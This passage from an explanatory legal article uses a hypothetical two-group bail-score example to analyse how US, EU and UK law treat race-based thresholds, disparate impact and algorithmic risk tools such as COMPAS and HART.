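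According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023), the other objections to the admissions programmes were that their goals were too vague for a judge to measure, that they used race as a negative or a stereotype, and that they had no end point. A county could answer the first objection better than Harvard did, because it can measure a gap in false positive rates. The others would be harder to answer. Lowering group B's threshold to 20% would jail 300 more people because of their race. Raising group A's threshold would jail no additional people, but a man in group B with a 60% risk could still complain that he would be free if he belonged to group A. The county would also need separate thresholds for as long as risk differed between the groups.

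A government may treat groups differently to remedy past discrimination, but only in narrow circumstances. Under *Callais*, it must identify the specific discrimination, define the injury precisely and have strong evidence that its remedy is necessary. A general history of unequal treatment is not enough. Suppose a judge found that police had unlawfully arrested 200 members of group A. The county could delete those arrests and recalculate the scores, which would help the people the police had wronged. A higher threshold for everyone in group A would also help people the police had never stopped, so it would probably still be unlawful.

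Courts are less strict about rules that treat men and women differently, but they still demand a strong justification. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21, although the state had statistics on young men's drinking.

### Choosing among race-blind models

A county could instead compare several models that do not use race to score people and pick one with a smaller gap. Everyone would face the same rule, so the strongest objection to separate thresholds would not apply. The Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that a neutral law is intentionally discriminatory only if the government adopted it because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld new admissions criteria at a selective Virginia high school, although the school board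 had wanted more racial diversity. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the main precedent on the other side. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because almost no Black candidates would have been promoted, and the Supreme Court ruled that this broke employment law. Replacing a working model because of its racial results may resemble what New Haven did, but the firefighters had studied for the exam and passed it, whereas no defendant has earned a score from a particular model. *Ricci* also allowed employers to consider how to make a test fair to all races before giving it. A county that compares models before using any of them is closer to an employer designing a test than to one discarding its results.

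Under *Callais*, people who challenge an electoral map can offer alternatives, provided they draw them without using race and the alternatives meet all the state's legitimate goals. If the state rejects every such map without a legitimate reason, a court may strongly suspect a racial motive. By analogy, a county would look suspicious if it rejected an equally accurate race-blind model with a smaller racial gap in error rates and could not explain why. But the ruling also treats any role for race in government decisions as a departure from the normal rule. An opponent could use that against a developer who trains a model with a penalty for racial gaps, even if the finished model does not take race as an input.

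Choosing between two equally accurate race-blind models therefore seems likely to survive a legal challenge, while a training penalty that gives up accuracy to narrow a racial gap is more vulnerable to one. No Supreme Court decision settles either question. The federal government's advice is also inconsistent. In December 2025, the Justice Department dropped a rule partly because the rule pushed organisations to consider race. Pillsbury's *U.S. DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* points out that, five months earlier, the Attorney General had recommended that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

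### Disparate impact and less discriminatory alternatives

The single 50% threshold raises the opposite problem, since it ignores race but burdens group A more. Disparate-impact law covers neutral policies of this kind, even when nobody intended to discriminate. Courts usually apply it in three steps:

1. The challenger shows that the policy has a disproportionate effect on a protected group.
2. The organisation shows that the policy is necessary for a legitimate purpose.
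3. The challenger can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same purpose.

For groups A and B, the third step depends on how well the alternative has to work. If it must be equally effective, the challenger loses when scores are exact, because no alternative is as effective as the 50% threshold. With real scores the challenger has a better chance, because equally accurate models with smaller gaps may exist. The result also depends on how the county weighs the two errors. If its own officials have written that a wrongful detention is twice as bad as a missed offender, a challenger can argue that a single threshold of 67% would serve the county's purpose better and leave a gap of only 10 points.

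Federal law now offers little basis for such a challenge. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a racially unequal effect does not by itself violate the Equal Protection Clause. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers organisations that receive federal money, also prohibits only intentional discrimination. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI prohibited criteria with a discriminatory effect as well. *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) barred private individuals from suing under those regulations, which left enforcement to federal agencies.

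An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) removed it from the department's own Title VI rules, effective immediately on December 10, 2025. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June. A police department or court that receives Justice Department grants can therefore use the 50% threshold without risking a disparate-impact case under that department's Title VI rules.

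State law can still forbid practices that are discriminatory in effect. An Illinois statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Discrimination prohibited* as it stood in January 2025, bars state, county and local government from using criteria that have the effect of discriminating by race, and it lets anyone harmed sue. Chicago residents used it to challenge the city's police deployment, arguing that Black and Latino neighbourhoods waited longer for officers to answer emergency calls. In *Central Austin Neighborhood Association v. City of Chicago* (2013), an appeals court allowed the case to proceed. The statute can therefore cover under-protection as well as over-policing, though it is uncertain how a court would apply it to a bail score.

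Other states have concentrated on private decisions. New Jersey has put its three-step test in writing through regulations, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025). The firm expects enforcement to focus on hiring tools and on screening by credit or criminal history. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *The State of Employment Law* (2026), New York also adopted a ban in late 2025, and Illinois will extend its protections to employees in January 2027.

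Colorado has moved the other way. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as lending and hiring. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, and the U.S. Department of Justice sought to join the case, as it announced in *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The department argued that a duty to prevent unintended disparities itself violates equal protection because companies could meet it only by discriminating, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains. Less than three weeks later, Colorado replaced the law with a version that drops the duty and takes effect in January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

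If courts accepted the federal argument, the Illinois statute would be vulnerable too. The argument is strongest where the only way to reduce a disparity is to treat people differently by race, as with the exact scores for groups A and B, and weaker where an organisation can switch to an equally accurate race-blind model. *Callais* holds that Congress cannot use its power to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which protects voting rights, to ban disparate impact alone. That does not settle the matter, because a state legislature does not need that power to regulate its own counties.

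### Risk scores at sentencing

The leading American judgment on risk scores concerns due process, the right to fair legal procedures. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the rating when ruling out probation and imposed sentences that included six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not check a secret formula, that the score described groups rather than him, and that it improperly took account of his sex.

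In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal but limited how judges can use the tool. A score can help a judge decide whether to divert someone from prison, whether supervision in the community would be safe, and what conditions to impose. It cannot determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must have independent reasons for the sentence. The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate, because a judge who decides that supervision would be unsafe will usually choose prison. Loomis lost because the trial judge had given other reasons and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

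Reports containing a COMPAS score must also include a written warning that some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. Other required warnings cover the secret formula, the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin at the time, and the need to keep checking accuracy as populations change. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not require the state to reduce any disparity. It also did not decide whether using sex in a score violates equal protection, because Loomis had not raised that claim.

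Under *Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge could not use any of the thresholds for groups A and B as an automatic rule for imprisonment, even one with equal error rates. The *Loomis* limits would allow Virginia's score for diverting low-risk drug and property offenders, but not its score for lengthening the sentences of sexual offenders. The ruling binds only Wisconsin courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to review it in 2017.

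### The European Union

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to predict whether a person will commit an offence based solely on profiling (automatically evaluating someone from personal data) or on personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that help a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to the crime. Forecasts about places are also generally outside the ban, according to the European Commission's guidelines.

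The word "solely" leaves room for disagreement. A tool like HART, the English custody model, scores people whom police have arrested, so verifiable facts link them to a suspected crime. But it predicts whether they will offend in future, not whether they committed that crime, and it relies heavily on age and criminal history. A police force would argue that an officer considers other evidence before deciding, while a critic would reply that the forecast still comes from profiling alone.

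Tools for predicting offending or reoffending that fall outside the ban are classed as high-risk when police use them. Their developers will have to examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to reduce those biases, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and allow for human oversight. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to December 2, 2027. Until then, police in the EU are still subject to the ban and to existing law, including a 2016 directive on police data. The directive prohibits profiling that results in discrimination based on race, which would make separate racial thresholds very hard to defend.

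### The United Kingdom

British law puts more weight on what officials find out before they act. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which applies to England, Wales and Scotland, requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. This public sector equality duty governs how an authority makes a decision and does not require a particular result. It applies to the police but not to judges acting as judges.

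The leading case on algorithms is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Police in Cardiff had used live facial recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist, and Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued. A lower court found no breach of the equality duty because there was no clear evidence that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data for commercial reasons, but the judges said this did not relieve the police of their duty. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the state could rely on a secret formula as long as judges received a warning.

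The force had looked at the sex and race of people whom the system wrongly matched. The Court of Appeal noted that this could not reveal bias without the same information about everyone the cameras had scanned, which the force deleted almost at once to protect privacy. The police had the false positives but not the number of innocent people scanned, which they needed to calculate a false positive rate.

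A British force that used the same 50% threshold for groups A and B would therefore have to measure the 34-point gap and consider alternatives, but the duty would not require it to close the gap. The threshold could still be indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact, unless the force showed that it was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Separate racial thresholds would probably be direct discrimination, to which that defence does not apply. In 2004, the House of Lords ruled against immigration officers in Prague who had questioned Roma travellers more closely than others, even though the Roma were statistically more likely to seek asylum. A force might argue that a higher threshold for group A was lawful positive action to overcome a disadvantage, but it would have to explain why releasing equally risky people at different rates was proportionate.

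### Which policies could a public body choose?

The table applies these rules assuming that groups A and B are racial groups. It covers an American county making bail decisions and a British police force making custody decisions, assuming that a human makes the final decision in both.

| Policy | American county | British police force |
|---|---|---|
| 50% threshold for both groups | Probably lawful under federal law; open to challenge in a state like Illinois | Lawful if the force has investigated the gap and can justify the threshold |
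| 80% threshold for both groups | Probably lawful, especially if the reason is the harm of detention | Probably lawful on the same conditions |
| Higher threshold or a release lottery for group A only | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful, though positive action is arguable |
| Lower threshold for group B only | Almost certainly unlawful | Almost certainly unlawful |
| Equally accurate race-blind model with a smaller gap | Probably lawful, but lawyers disagree about how far race can guide the choice | Probably lawful |

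Collecting better data is also a safe choice if the county gathers the same information about everyone. Information about group A would narrow the gap most, but interviewing only its members would be another racial distinction. The county should therefore ask both groups the same questions and use the answers to improve whichever scores it can.

None of these legal systems is known to specify how much accuracy to trade for less disparity. Under strict scrutiny a racial distinction must be necessary, the AI Act requires appropriate accuracy, and under British law a policy must be proportionate. The best-known number in this area comes from the four-fifths rule, a guideline that American employment regulators adopted in 1978. It treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. If release counts as selection, the 50% threshold releases 30% of group A and 70% of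 group B, a ratio of 43%. The 80% threshold gives a ratio of 78%, just short of the guideline, and the lottery in group A gives 97%. The rule does not specify how many extra errors a county should accept to raise the ratio.

Some versions of the disparate-impact test require that an alternative work equally well, which is the closest the law comes to setting how much extra error to accept for a smaller gap between groups' error rates. Under that standard, a public body never has to accept a single extra error to narrow the gap. Where the standard is looser, judges decide case by case how much worse an alternative can be.
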